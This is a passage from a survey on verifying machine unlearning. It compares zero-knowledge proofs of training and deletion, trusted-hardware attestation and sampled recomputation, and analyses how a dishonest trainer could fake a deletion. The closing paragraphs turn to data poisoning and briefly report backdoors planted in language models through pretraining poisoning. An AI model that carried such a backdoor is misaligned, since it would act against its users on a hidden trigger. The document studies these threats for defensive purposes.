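To rule out a faked deletion, the company would have to prove what it did with record 5, and a single proof at the moment of deletion is not enough. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that it would leave the original training unproven, so the company could correctly run a deletion procedure on a model whose training history it had invented. The company could also delete record 5 and later train on it again. The researchers' protocol, first released in 2022 and published in revised form in 2025, therefore requires a proof at every update of the model, each linked to the one before.

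### Agreed functions and published hashes

Before training starts, the company and the hospitals agree on three functions. One creates the initial model, one trains it on new records, and one removes records from it. All three are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same model. When training needs random choices, the functions derive them from a seed, a fixed starting number in the public settings.

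After every update, the company publishes four hashes that commit it to the model, the list of training records, the list of deleted records, and the "state", which is whatever the functions need for the next update, such as the training records themselves. The two lists contain only hashes of records, so no hospital sees another's data. Each record's hash also covers its owner's name.

The company publishes a proof with the hashes. To build it, the company rewrites the whole update as a long series of equations, called constraints, that use only addition and multiplication. The earlier training step, in which the model's parameter moved from 0.50 to 0.46, would become equations such as 0.46 = 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.4, along with others that derive the 0.4 from the records. The proof shows that the company knows values that satisfy all the equations and match the published hashes, without revealing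 those values. Some calculations do not fit this form, so for neural networks Eisenhofer and colleagues had to replace the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that each neuron applies to its input, with a cubic polynomial.

### Hospital B deletes record 5

At the start both lists are empty. The three hospitals send in their eight records, and the company trains on them and publishes a proof of training. This proof establishes that:

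- the new training list is the old one plus the hashes of the new records;
- none of the new records is on the deleted list;
- the deleted list has not changed;
- the new model and state are what the training function returns for the old state and the new records.

Some weeks later, hospital A withdraws record 2. Hospital B then asks the company to delete record 5, and hospital C asks it to delete record 7. The company handles these two requests together. It runs the unlearning function, which here retrains the model on the five remaining records. It then moves the hashes of records 5 and 7 from the training list to the end of the deleted list. A proof of deletion establishes that the company carried out these steps correctly.

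Hospital B can check that proof, but it cannot tell from four hashes whether record 5 is among the deleted records. The company shows this with a hash chain. Let $H$ be the hash function and $h_i$ the hash of record $i$. The published hash of the deleted list is the last value of this chain:

$$c_0=H(\text{start}),\qquad c_1=H(c_0,h_2),\qquad c_2=H(c_1,h_5),\qquad c_3=H(c_2,h_7)$$

The company sends hospital B $c_1$ and $h_7$. Hospital B computes $h_5$ from its own copy of record 5, then calculates $H(H(c_1,h_5),h_7)$ and compares the result with the published $c_3$. If they match, record 5 is on the deleted list, because reaching $c_3$ any other way would require two inputs with the same hash. The update proofs also show that the two lists share no entries, so record 5 is not on the training list.

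Proving that a record is on the deleted list takes less work than proving that it is not on the training list, which is usually much longer. The company has to send one more hash for every record after record 5 on the deleted list. Wang and colleagues object that this becomes a lot of work as the list grows, although it took less than a second with ten deletions.

If the company later tried to add hospital B's record 5 to a new batch of training data, it would have to prove that $h_5$ is not on the deleted list, which is false. But somebody has to check these later proofs. Eisenhofer and colleagues consider an honest majority of owners enough, so hospital B can stop participating once it has confirmed that its record was deleted. They also suggest that an auditor could check the proofs for all the owners. In practice, the owners would need a way to report invalid proofs and penalize the company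 for them.

### The security game

Eisenhofer and colleagues define security as a game against a dishonest trainer. The trainer may choose the records itself and publish any sequence of hashes and proofs. It wins if every proof passes the check and, for some owner $u$ and data $d$,

$$(u,d)\in D_{k-1}\setminus D_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad (u,d)\in D_\ell\quad\text{with } k<\ell$$

where $D_i$ is the set of training records after update $i$. In words, the trainer proves the deletion of a record at update $k$ and has the same record back in the training set at a later update $\ell$.

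They prove that a trainer with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of winning, assuming that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash and that nobody can produce a valid proof without knowing values that satisfy the equations. The hospitals see only hashes, so the second assumption is needed to guarantee that actual lists of records lie behind them.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the trainer has won. The hash chain shows that the record was on the deleted list at update $k$. Every later proof shows that this list only grew, so the record is still on it at update $\ell$. The proofs also show that the deleted list and the training list share no entries, so the record cannot be in the training set at update $\ell$.

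The theorem concerns the lists, and it holds for any unlearning function the parties agree on, even a useless one. Eisenhofer and colleagues compare this to the start of a secure internet connection, where both sides agree on an encryption method and a weak choice makes the whole connection less secure. If the agreed function is approximate, the model can retain traces of record 5 even when that record is no longer on the training list.

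The game also counts only records that were in the training set, and the protocol gives an owner no proof that its records were. Suppose the company changes one digit of record 5 before it hashes the record and trains on the altered version. When hospital B asks for deletion, the company puts the hash of the genuine record on the deleted list. Removing that hash from the training list has no effect because it was never there, and the published equations do not check for this. All proofs pass, and the altered record stays in the model. Hospital B could prevent this by demanding proof, when it contributes the record, that the record's exact hash is on the training list.

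### What the proofs cost

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the protocol on a server with 256 GB of memory, using very small models, all with fewer than 50 parameters. Training made three passes over 100 records with 10 features each. Proving the training took about four and a half minutes for linear regression, five minutes for logistic regression, ten minutes for a neural network with two hidden neurons and 24 minutes for a network with four. Checking the proof took 1 minute 36 seconds for linear regression and 6 minutes 42 seconds for the largest network.

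A variant of the same proof system reduces the checking time to under a second, but proving then takes about 34 minutes even for linear regression, and every owner must first do eight minutes of one-time preparation.

The proving time rises roughly in proportion to the amount of data. On public datasets, it ranged from 2 minutes 22 seconds for 600 values (100 records with 6 features) to 13 minutes 36 seconds for 3,324 values. If the trend continued, proving that a linear regression was trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST would take more than four months.

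For deletions, the cost depends on the unlearning method. These are the figures for removing 10 of the 100 records from the linear regression model:

| Unlearning method | Constraints | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the records | 8.1 million | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Subtracting the stored updates of the records | 0.6 million | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Raising the loss on the records | 0.9 million | 53 s | 20 s |

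Retraining repeats nearly the whole training computation, so proving it takes about as much work as proving the original training. Subtracting stored updates needs the fewest constraints, but the company must also prove that the stored updates are the genuine ones from training. That requires a lot of hashing, and the resulting equations have more terms. Raising the loss requires no stored updates and takes the least computation to prove. But both faster methods are approximate, so the company would be proving only that it correctly carried out a procedure that may leave some of record 5's influence in place.

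These times exclude the translation of each update into equations, which took between 17 seconds and 49 minutes. Translation took longest for deletion by retraining. According to Wang and colleagues, removing records changes the structure of the equations, so the company has to repeat the translation for every deletion.

### A mask in place of changing lists

Wang and colleagues designed zkUnlearner to avoid this. The committed dataset and the equations stay the same, and a second commitment fixes a mask, which holds a 1 for every record in use and a 0 for every deleted one. The training equations multiply each record's contribution by its entry in the mask. For linear regression, the gradient for the parameter $w_j$ becomes, up to a constant factor,

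$$\frac{1}{\hat N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_{i,j}\,b_i\,(\hat y_i-y_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \hat N=\sum_{i=1}^{N}b_i$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is feature $j$ of record $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction, $y_i$ is the correct value and $b_i$ is the mask entry. A record with $b_i=0$ adds nothing to the sum, and $\hat N$ counts only the records still in use. After each request the company retrains from scratch with the new mask, so the unlearning is exact.

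Hospital B starts with the mask (1, 1, 1) for its records 4, 5 and 6. To delete record 5, it privately sends the company the mask (1, 0, 1). The company publishes a commitment to this mask, and hospital B checks the commitment and signs it. Because of the signature, the company cannot delete more or less than hospital B asked for, and hospital B cannot later deny making the request.

To make deletions permanent, the company has to combine every request with the previous mask:

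$$\text{new mask}=\text{old mask AND request}$$

An entry of the new mask is 1 only if it is 1 in both the old mask and the request, so neither a careless hospital nor a dishonest company can turn a 0 back into a 1. Suppose the old mask is (1, 0, 1) because hospital B has already deleted record 5. If B later deletes record 4 and mistakenly enters a 1 for record 5, it sends (0, 1, 1). The new mask is then (0, 0, 1), and record 5 stays deleted.

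A larger mask with one entry per feature lets owners delete individual features, so Hospital B could withdraw its patients' ages and leave their scans in the training data. Another version corrects wrong labels by flipping them, but a second flip restores the old label.

The mask also hides who deleted what. A hospital that requested no deletion gets a commitment to a mask full of ones, which nobody else can tell apart from the other commitments. In the older protocol, hospital B receives the hash of record 7 as part of its proof. This hash contains no secret random number, so hospital B could confirm a correct guess at a short record, though it could hardly guess a scan. Wang and colleagues say that the older protocol reveals the number and position of the deleted records to everyone, but as Eisenhofer and colleagues describe it, only an owner that requested a deletion receives part of the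 chain.

Keeping the dataset fixed seems to force the company to keep the data that hospital B asked it to delete, a drawback that Wang and colleagues do not discuss. The original commitment still covers record 5, and the company has to prove every later retraining against that commitment. To do so, it appears to need the record's original values, even though the mask multiplies them by zero. In the older protocol with retraining, the company needs only the hash of a record once it is on the deleted list.

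### Minibatches that the trainer cannot choose

A proof of training checks every step exactly, with no tolerance for rounding errors, so a forged log of the kind described above would fail. But the company could still retrain on minibatches it selects to imitate the deleted record, as Zhang and colleagues did. A valid proof could cover such a run, because every calculation in it is correct.

Wang and colleagues therefore use a verifiable random function to prevent the company from choosing the minibatches itself. The company holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The function takes the secret key and an input, and computes a number that looks random and a proof that the number is correct, which anyone can check with the public key. The company cannot pick the number, because each combination of key and input has only one valid result. It converts the number into a position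 in the dataset, adds the record at that position to the minibatch, and repeats this until the minibatch is full.

For a dataset of 256 records with one deleted and minibatches of 10, a trainer that chooses freely has

$$\binom{255}{10}\approx 2.7\times10^{17}$$

possible minibatches for every step. With a verifiable random function, it gets the $\lceil 256/10\rceil=26$ minibatches that the function produces for each epoch. Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn minibatch gives nearly the same step as some minibatch that contains the deleted record. Wang and colleagues compare the chances of finding at least one such match:

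$$1-(1-p)^{2.7\times10^{17}}\quad\text{with free choice}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-p)^{26}\quad\text{with prescribed minibatches}$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a trainer that chooses its minibatches freely is practically certain to find a match, while one that must use the prescribed minibatches has a 0.003% chance. If $p$ is 10%, the chance is 94% even with prescribed minibatches. Wang and colleagues do not know $p$, which they say depends on the model, the data and the size of the permitted error, and they leave the question to future research. They show that prescribing the minibatches leaves the trainer far fewer options, but they do not put a limit on the probability of approximate forging.

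The formula may also overstate the danger because it counts a match with any combination of records that includes the deleted one. There are so many combinations that an honest minibatch may resemble one of them by accident. A trainer that wants to preserve the old model has a harder task, because it has to imitate particular steps of the old training run and the random function allows only one minibatch at each step.

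This protection fails if the company can repeat the draw. The company registers its own key pair, and the paper does not specify which inputs it must use. Suppose one minibatch in a thousand imitates a given old step well enough, and the company has to imitate 30 steps. If it can choose a new input at every step, it needs about 1,000 attempts per step, or 30,000 in total, which is feasible. If the inputs are fixed and it can change only its key, each key determines all 30 minibatches at once, so it would have to try about $10^{90}$ keys, which is impossible.

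A fixed rule should therefore determine the inputs, for example from the number of the retraining run, the epoch and the step. Wang and colleagues also allow the company to generate the random numbers long in advance. A company that knows them before it commits to the dataset could arrange the records in a convenient order. Adding a public random value that nobody knows until after the commitment would prevent this.

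The protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues updates the model with one record at a time, and they ran their experiments with a batch size of 1. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that the protocol works only with full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset. The protocol's functions are deterministic and take any randomness from a stored seed, which is part of the public settings before the first record arrives. The trainer therefore cannot select convenient minibatches during retraining.

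The criticism is partly fair because the trainer has some influence on the order of training. It may create the public settings itself, and it may decide which requests to process together. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not analyse what a trainer could gain from this influence, and using it would not count as cheating in their security game.

### Records with nearly the same gradient

Random minibatches do not help if the dataset contains a gradient replica, which is another record with nearly the same gradient as the deleted one. In the earlier example, record 5 had a gradient of 0.20 and record 8 had 0.21, so training on either one changes the model in almost the same way, whoever chooses the minibatches. An exact duplicate has the same effect as the deleted record at every step.

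Wang and colleagues propose that the company compare each record $m$ in the minibatch with the deleted record $u$ before every update, and prove in zero knowledge whether

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_m,y_m)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_u,y_u)\|\le\xi$$

for an agreed threshold $\xi$. With a threshold of 0.02, the check would flag record 8. The company would have to keep record 5 until the end of the retraining, because it needs the record's gradient at every new state of the model.

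A flagged record does not show that anyone has cheated. Record 8 belongs to a different patient in a different hospital, and hospital C is entitled to contribute it. The threshold is also hard to set. Suliman and colleagues found that the gradients of well-learned records become small late in training, so a fixed threshold could flag most of the minibatch. The check also compares records one at a time, so it may miss several records that together imitate the deleted one even if none resembles it. Wang and colleagues suggest deleting the replicas as well, but acknowledge that this could infringe other owners' rights and that malicious owners could abuse it.

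The published timings for zkUnlearner cover a single training step with 50 records. Proving the step took 0.37 seconds for linear regression with four features and 0.94 seconds for a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. The replica check took another 0.62 seconds. Each proof is 192 bytes long and takes 0.2 seconds to check. Adding the mask increased the number of constraints by 1.6% for linear regression and 0.17% for the network. The timings do not include a separate figure for the random function.

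These figures are not comparable with the much longer times, in minutes, that Eisenhofer and colleagues report, because the models, computers and proof systems differ. A full training run also has many steps. With 60,000 records and minibatches of 50, one epoch has 1,200 steps, so proving it would take about 19 minutes for a network with about 40 parameters.

The proof system in the zkUnlearner experiments also needs a trusted setup, a preparatory step that uses secret random numbers and took 8.9 seconds. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs, so the company must not carry out the setup alone. For the older protocol, Eisenhofer and colleagues chose a proof system that needs no trusted setup. Wang and colleagues say that the older protocol needs a new trusted setup for every deletion, which would be true with their own proof system but is not true with the one Eisenhofer and colleagues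 chose.

### What the proofs leave open

Neither design can show that the company has erased its raw copy of record 5. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest adding a proof of secure erasure, which would also save owners from having to check all later updates, but they describe this as a difficult problem itself. The work they cite deals with small embedded devices. A company with cloud storage could erase one copy and keep another elsewhere.

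The proofs also don't show that the company is using the committed model, so it could keep serving the old one. To prevent this, the company would have to prove that each answer came from the model that matches the published hash. Such proofs of inference exist, and Eisenhofer and colleagues treat them as a separate problem.

All owners must also see the same sequence of hashes. Otherwise the company could show hospital B a history in which record 5 is gone and show everyone else one in which it remains, both with valid proofs. Recording the hashes in a public log that nobody can rewrite would prevent this.

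The last gap arises because each record's hash includes the owner's name. If the company re-enters record 5 under an invented fourth hospital's name, the hash changes and the check against the deleted list finds no match. Eisenhofer and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from scope in the first version of their paper.

### Finding a deleted record under another name

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) presents a protocol from Delft University of Technology for a closely related problem. A bank suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank cannot show its records to an auditor without disclosing the data it wants to protect. An ordinary proof of training does not help either, because the company can commit to stolen data and prove that it trained on them correctly.

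Before training starts, the bank publishes a commitment to its set of records, and the company publishes a separate commitment to every record in its training data. After training, the company proves that it carried out each training step correctly. The bank then proves, for each commitment on the company's list, whether the record is in the bank's set. The auditor checks these proofs and learns which training records also belong to the bank, but not what they contain. The bank cannot lie in its proofs without contradicting its own commitment. It must publish that commitment before the company publishes its list, because otherwise it could copy entries from the list and accuse an innocent company.

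In the earlier example, hospital B would take the bank's place and commit to record 5. The company's commitments depend only on a record's features and label, so an exact copy of record 5 would show up even under a different name. Proofs of absence are just as useful, because they could confirm that the company retrained a model without a deleted record.

Sharma tested the protocol with linear and logistic regression on credit card data. The company's training set had 4,096 records, and the share that came from the bank varied from 5% to 100%. The auditor identified every record correctly, but the experiment included no attempt to cheat, so it shows only that honest proofs pass. Checking a proof took about 4.5 milliseconds for a record in the bank's set and 11.5 milliseconds for one outside it, so 4,096 absent records would take about 47 seconds. In separate tests with up to 256 records and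 23 features, the company needed up to 3 seconds to prove each training step, and the auditor needed about half a second to check it.

The protocol does not yet stop a dishonest company from hiding a record it trained on. The company commits to its data twice, once feature by feature for the proof of training and once record by record for the comparison with the bank's set, but nothing forces the two commitments to contain the same data. The company could train on record 5 and replace it with a harmless record in the second commitment, and both checks would pass. Sharma explicitly assumes that the two commitments match and makes enforcing this the first priority for future work.

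Even with that gap closed, the comparison would find only exact copies. Changing one digit of a patient's age or one pixel of a scan produces a different commitment, but the model learns almost the same thing from it. Matching also requires both sides to derive the same value from the same record, which seems to rule out the secret random number that normally hides the contents of a commitment. Without that number, anyone who can guess a complete record could test whether the company trained on it. A match may also be a coincidence if records contain little more than an age and a diagnosis, because two patients can easily share both.

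## Do such proofs work for large models, and can trusted hardware replace them?

Eisenhofer et al. and Wang et al. timed their proofs of deletion on models with fewer than 50 parameters, while current language models have billions. How far a proof can scale depends on what it has to show. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems by what they prove: that a committed model gave a certain answer, that every training step was correct, or that the training or the finished model has some agreed property. To prove exact unlearning by retraining, the company must prove that every step was correct, which takes more computation the longer the run.

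### Proving every step

Garg and colleagues published one of the first practical proofs of training in 2023. It covers the whole training run but works only for logistic regression. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), generating this proof for a model with about 1,000 parameters takes ten minutes, plus another hour for the commitment, and the proof is 350 MB.

A year later, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which proves every training step of a neural network. Each new proof shows that the current step is correct and that a valid proof exists for the steps before it. This keeps the proof from growing with every step (*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, 2023). For a version of the image-recognition network VGG-11 with 10.1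 million parameters, the proof is 1.63 MB and an owner can check it in 0.13 seconds.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out that any proof that follows the training step by step still requires the company to do work in proportion to the number of steps. Kaizen needs 882 seconds per step, so 10,000 steps would take 102 days to prove. *zkDL* (2023) takes less than a second per step for a network of about the same size, or under three hours for 10,000 steps. It runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and combines the proofs for different layers and steps. The two systems used different networks and hardware, so the difference in speed is weak evidence of which proof method is better.

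The company could also prove only some of the steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two such systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, which generate proofs for randomly sampled epochs and steps. If each step has a probability $p$ of being in the sample and the company cheats in $k$ steps, the chance of catching it is

$$P(\text{caught})=1-(1-p)^k$$

With proofs for a 1% sample of steps, a company that falsifies 500 steps gets caught 99.3% of the time. But in the earlier example of a 30-epoch run, keeping the influence of record 5 takes only 30 false steps, and the company would be caught 26% of the time. Raising this to 99% would require proofs for about 14% of all steps.

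### Fine-tuning with a small adapter

Companies often fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further for a particular task. They can save computation by freezing the model and training only an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. LoRA, a common method, trains two narrow matrices $B$ and $A$ and adds their product to a frozen matrix $W$, so the model calculates with $W+BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so together they contain only 65,536 numbers.

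Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a proof of every step of adapter training. It shows that each minibatch came from the committed dataset, that the company calculated the loss and gradients as agreed, and that it updated the adapter correctly. On a server with two to four GPUs, proving a step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, for texts of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At the lower rate, a run of 10,000 steps costs

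$$10{,}000\times 16.8\text{ s}=168{,}000\text{ s}\approx 47\text{ hours}$$

Generating the proofs takes 87 hours at rank 16, and 111 hours at rank 8 with texts twice as long. Combining the 10,000 proofs into one takes another 8.7 minutes, and a laptop can check the final proof in 0.18 seconds. Several servers could share the work to finish sooner.

If hospital B then withdraws a record, the company has to do much of this again. Akgül and colleagues suggest replaying only the affected steps, but for exact unlearning these include every step after the record's first use. The proof also covers only the fine-tuning data, so it cannot show that the original language model was never trained on record 5.

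The 17-second figure needs some caution. The experimental set-up specifies the adapter, the data and the hardware, but not the size of the frozen model. The paper's cost estimate includes the adapter's parameters and the attention calculations, but omits the multiplications by the frozen matrices, which every training step also requires. Liang and colleagues estimate that it takes 41 to 59 seconds to prove how a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters processes one text of 512 tokens, without any training. Akgül and colleagues use minibatches of 64 texts, each four times as long, and also prove the gradients and the update. Unless their proof system is far faster, either the frozen model must be much smaller or the proof must leave out part of the step.

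Their proof also accepts small errors, because it replaces some functions with approximations and rounds all numbers to a fixed precision. The earlier proofs for tiny models allow no such tolerance. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that a loose tolerance weakens the guarantee, and a company could use it to hide small changes. The approximations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by only 2% to 3%.

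### Proving a score and not the training

Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove each step. The auditor and the company first agree on a measure, such as the loss. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the company has committed to its model, so the company cannot adjust the model to suit them. The company then proves the committed model's score on these texts.

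The proving time does not depend on the length of the training run. It is an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to one of the smaller models takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the company has to do this only once per model. Liang and colleagues estimated the proving times by adding up measurements of the separate operations on synthetic data, rather than by timing a complete proof.

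The proof does not show how the company trained the model or on which data, even though the paper's title includes the words "proof of training". It could still make the outside tests for deletion more reliable. An auditor could submit record 5 as the test text and ask for a proof of the loss, since an unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorised the record. The company could not substitute a prepared answer, because the loss has to come from the committed model. As with the accuracy test, an ordinary loss would not prove that the company had deleted the record.

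### How trusted hardware works

With trusted hardware, a processor vouches for the program that carried out the training, and the company does not have to turn the calculation into a mathematical proof. For the three hospitals, this would work as follows:

1. The processor isolates the program. It reserves an area of memory that the operating system and all other programs on the machine can neither read nor change.

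2. The processor measures the program. Before the program starts, the processor computes a hash of its code.

3. The processor signs an attestation. This statement contains the hash, a random number that hospital B has just sent, and a public encryption key that the program has created. The processor's maker certifies the signing key, which should never leave the protected hardware.

4. Hospital B checks the attestation before it releases any data. It verifies the signature, compares the hash with that of the training program it has inspected, and looks for its random number, which shows that the attestation is new. Only then does it encrypt records 4 to 6 with the program's key and send them.

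*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two benefits of such hardware. Integrity means assurance that the claimed program produced the result, and confidentiality means that outsiders cannot see the data. Here the company can be one of the outsiders. If the program releases only the finished model, the company never has a readable copy of record 5 to keep.

### Deletion inside an isolated program

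Weng and colleagues designed such a system for deletions in *Proof of Unlearning* (2022). It uses SGX, Intel's technology for isolating individual programs, and retrains only the affected part of the model, as in SISA. After a deletion, the processor signs a new attestation that covers the updated record lists. Hospital B can then check whether the company presented a fake model, carried out the deletion incorrectly or used the wrong model for later predictions. The cryptographic proofs of deletion do not rule out this last kind of cheating. A second isolated program can monitor the first and collect evidence of errors.

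These guarantees require that SGX works as promised, that the signatures and hashes are secure, and that all the isolated programs have no bugs. The last condition is demanding because an attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is correct. If a bug left record 5 in the training data, the attestation would still be valid.

In 2025, *Towards Reliable Forgetting* still described high computational overhead as a major obstacle for both trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs. Newer trusted hardware can isolate an entire virtual machine and include a GPU in the protected environment. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines Intel's TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Its attestation contains a separate attestation from the GPU and hashes of the dataset, the settings, and the model before and after training.

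Large datasets do not fit into protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order. The company could swap a record on the disk during training. To expose this, the program hashes each record together with its position at the moment it reads it, and multiplies the results:

$$H=\prod_i h(d_i\,\|\,i)^{m_i}\bmod q$$

Here $d_i$ is the record at position $i$, $m_i$ is the number of times the program read it, $h$ is a hash function and $q$ is a large prime. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, every random order gives the same value, but replacing a record with a different one changes it.

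Fine-tuning an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, took about four and a half hours. The hashing and attestation added 0.19% when the dataset was in protected memory and 1.40% when it was on disk. These percentages exclude any slowdown from isolation, because the comparison runs also took place inside TDX. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that isolation slows training on the H100 considerably, because data must pass between processor and GPU through encrypted buffers.

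The same system can attest that an answer came from a particular model, which would let doctors confirm that they are using the retrained one. For a session of 50 questions to the Llama model, attestation increased the total time from 227 to 256 seconds. For single questions, it roughly tripled the time, mainly because the program had to hash the whole model.

Hospital B cannot tell from a hash of the dataset whether record 5 is in it, so the isolated program would also have to search for the record and include the result in the attestation. Chantasantitam and colleagues allow for such checks but did not test one for deletion.

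### Recomputing random samples of a GPU's work

Many existing GPUs offer no isolation at all, and training entirely on an isolated main processor is slow. Ge and colleagues found that it took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary GPU training on their language tasks. In their design, an untrusted GPU calculates the gradients, while a small trusted core on the main processor keeps the model, supplies the randomness and recomputes randomly chosen steps. Whoever controls the GPU cannot tell in advance which steps the core will check. The design increased training time by only 4.4% to 14.9% when training adapters for GPT-2-medium and RoBERTa-large, two language models with roughly 350 million parameters each.

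As with training logs, rounding makes honest results differ slightly. A company could exploit any fixed tolerance by adding a small error in the same direction at every step, so the trusted core adds up the small deviations it finds and stops the run when the total exceeds a limit. If a deviation is unusually large, the core repeats the calculation at higher precision before accepting or rejecting it.

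The design is meant to show that the company trained with differential privacy, which means limiting each record's gradient and adding noise. Ge and colleagues tolerate up to about 50 manipulated steps, less than 1% of the run on the language tasks. In their experiments, 50 such steps improved the model by less than one point on every task but one, where the gain was 2.3 points. Membership inference tests showed no measurable additional leakage.

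They also derive a much worse case. Let $\varepsilon$ be the privacy limit that the company promised, with larger values meaning weaker protection. If the company manipulates $M$ of $T$ steps in training on $N$ records, the limit may rise to $\varepsilon'$, where

$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon}\approx\sqrt{1+\frac{M}{T}\,(4N^2-1)}$$

With 10,000 records, 10,000 steps and 50 manipulated steps, the promised limit becomes about 1,400 times weaker, but only if the company aims all its manipulation at one person. Ge and colleagues argue that a company seeking a better model has little reason to do this.

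That argument is much less reassuring for deletions. A company that wants to keep record 7, the only one with a rare disease, has a strong incentive to concentrate on that record. It needs only 30 false steps in a 30-epoch run, fewer than the 50 the design tolerates. Checking deletions this way would therefore require a higher sampling rate. If the core recomputed 10% of the steps, it would have a 96% chance of catching at least one of the 30 false ones.

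### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also recomputes random steps, but without special hardware. During training, a program on the company's machine records short fingerprints of the data, the parameters and the optimiser's state before and after each step. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one with a hash. The program uses a hash of the entry to determine whether to replay the step, and does so only after the company has committed to that step.

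Because hashing all the parameters at every step would be slow, the program multiplies each parameter matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix and hashes the much smaller result. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the parameters can leave this hash the same only if it affects many of them at once, which makes it easier to find by comparing randomly chosen parameters. With 1% of the steps replayed, training a model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

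The record also contains hashes of short passages from the training data, so an owner can search it for a text that the company should have deleted. Like Sharma's comparison of committed records, the search misses altered copies. It also relies on the company to declare all its data. In the experiments, the system almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it for an effective poisoning attack. But if a single undeclared text were used in 30 of the steps, replaying 1% of the steps would miss it 74% of the time.

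The low overhead depends on assuming that nobody can break the hashes or signatures, and that the company cannot forge, extract or alter the program that signs the entries. That program runs on the company's own machine and is protected only by obfuscation, which makes its code hard to understand. A company with full control of the machine can study the program for as long as it likes. Liu and Sharma call the program's security an engineering assumption and offer a cryptographic proof of its execution as a slower alternative.

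The verifier must also allow only one attempt per run and treat an aborted run as a failure. Otherwise the company could repeat the training until no false step is chosen for replay. With 30 false steps, a run passes 74% of the time, so the company would need only 1.35 attempts on average. Liu and Sharma put the average at about 100 full training runs, which is wrong when there are so few false steps.

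### Trusting the chip maker

Trusted hardware replaces trust in the company with trust in the chip maker. The hospitals have to believe that Intel or NVIDIA designed the isolation correctly, keeps its certification keys safe and does not certify false attestations. In 2025, several research teams with physical access to servers broke the attestation of Intel and AMD processors, which let them make untrustworthy programs appear genuine. Both makers replied that these products are not designed to withstand physical attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, along with side channels, which are indirect leaks such as differences in running time.

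This exclusion may be reasonable for a company that rents a server and wants to protect its data from other customers. It is a serious weakness if the trainer owns the server, because the trainer then has physical access to the hardware that is supposed to control it. The hospitals could insist that the company train in an independent data centre, but they would then have to trust the operator to keep the company away from the machines. The main advantage of a cryptographic proof is still that it requires no such trust, although it takes more computation.

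| Approach | What it guarantees | What owners must trust | Overhead | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every step (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | The company trained as agreed on the committed data | Cryptography | 882 s per step | 10.1 million parameters |
| Proof of every adapter step (Akgül and colleagues) | The same for fine-tuning, within a tolerance | Cryptography and the original language model | 16.8 to 31.2 s per step | Rank-16 adapter on a language model |
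| Proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model's score on chosen texts, not its training | Cryptography | 131 s per check at 13 billion parameters (estimate) | 13 billion parameters |
| Isolated processor and GPU (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | A known program produced the model from the hashed data | Chip makers, the program and whoever has physical access | 0.19% to 1.40% for fine-tuning, plus the cost of isolation | 8 billion parameters, adapter only |
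| Trusted core and untrusted GPU (Ge and colleagues) | Frequent cheating is likely to be caught | Chip maker, the program and whoever has physical access | 4.4% to 14.9% | About 350 million parameters, adapter only |
| Signed record with random replays (Liu and Sharma) | Frequent cheating is likely to be caught, and owners can search the declared data | Cryptography and an obfuscated program on the trainer's machine | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters |

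## What harm can poisoned data do, and can deletion undo it?

A proof of training constrains the company, but it doesn't stop a hospital from supplying false data. Suppose hospital B reverses the diagnosis in record 5 before it commits to its data. The commitment then fixes the false diagnosis, and the company's proof shows that it trained on record 5 as hospital B supplied it. Trusted hardware would attest to the same thing. A protocol that forces the company to use every committed record as agreed therefore also forces it to train on the poisoned one. At most, the commitment may later help to identify which hospital supplied that record.

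### What a malicious owner may want

Some owners may just want to lower the model's accuracy. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) altered 1,250 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on the altered set recognised 70% of new images correctly, compared with 89% for one trained without the poison. A trainer that tests its model on reliable data will notice a drop of this size, although it may not learn which records caused it.

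A backdoor need not cause such a drop. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors in language models with 4 billion parameters. These models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

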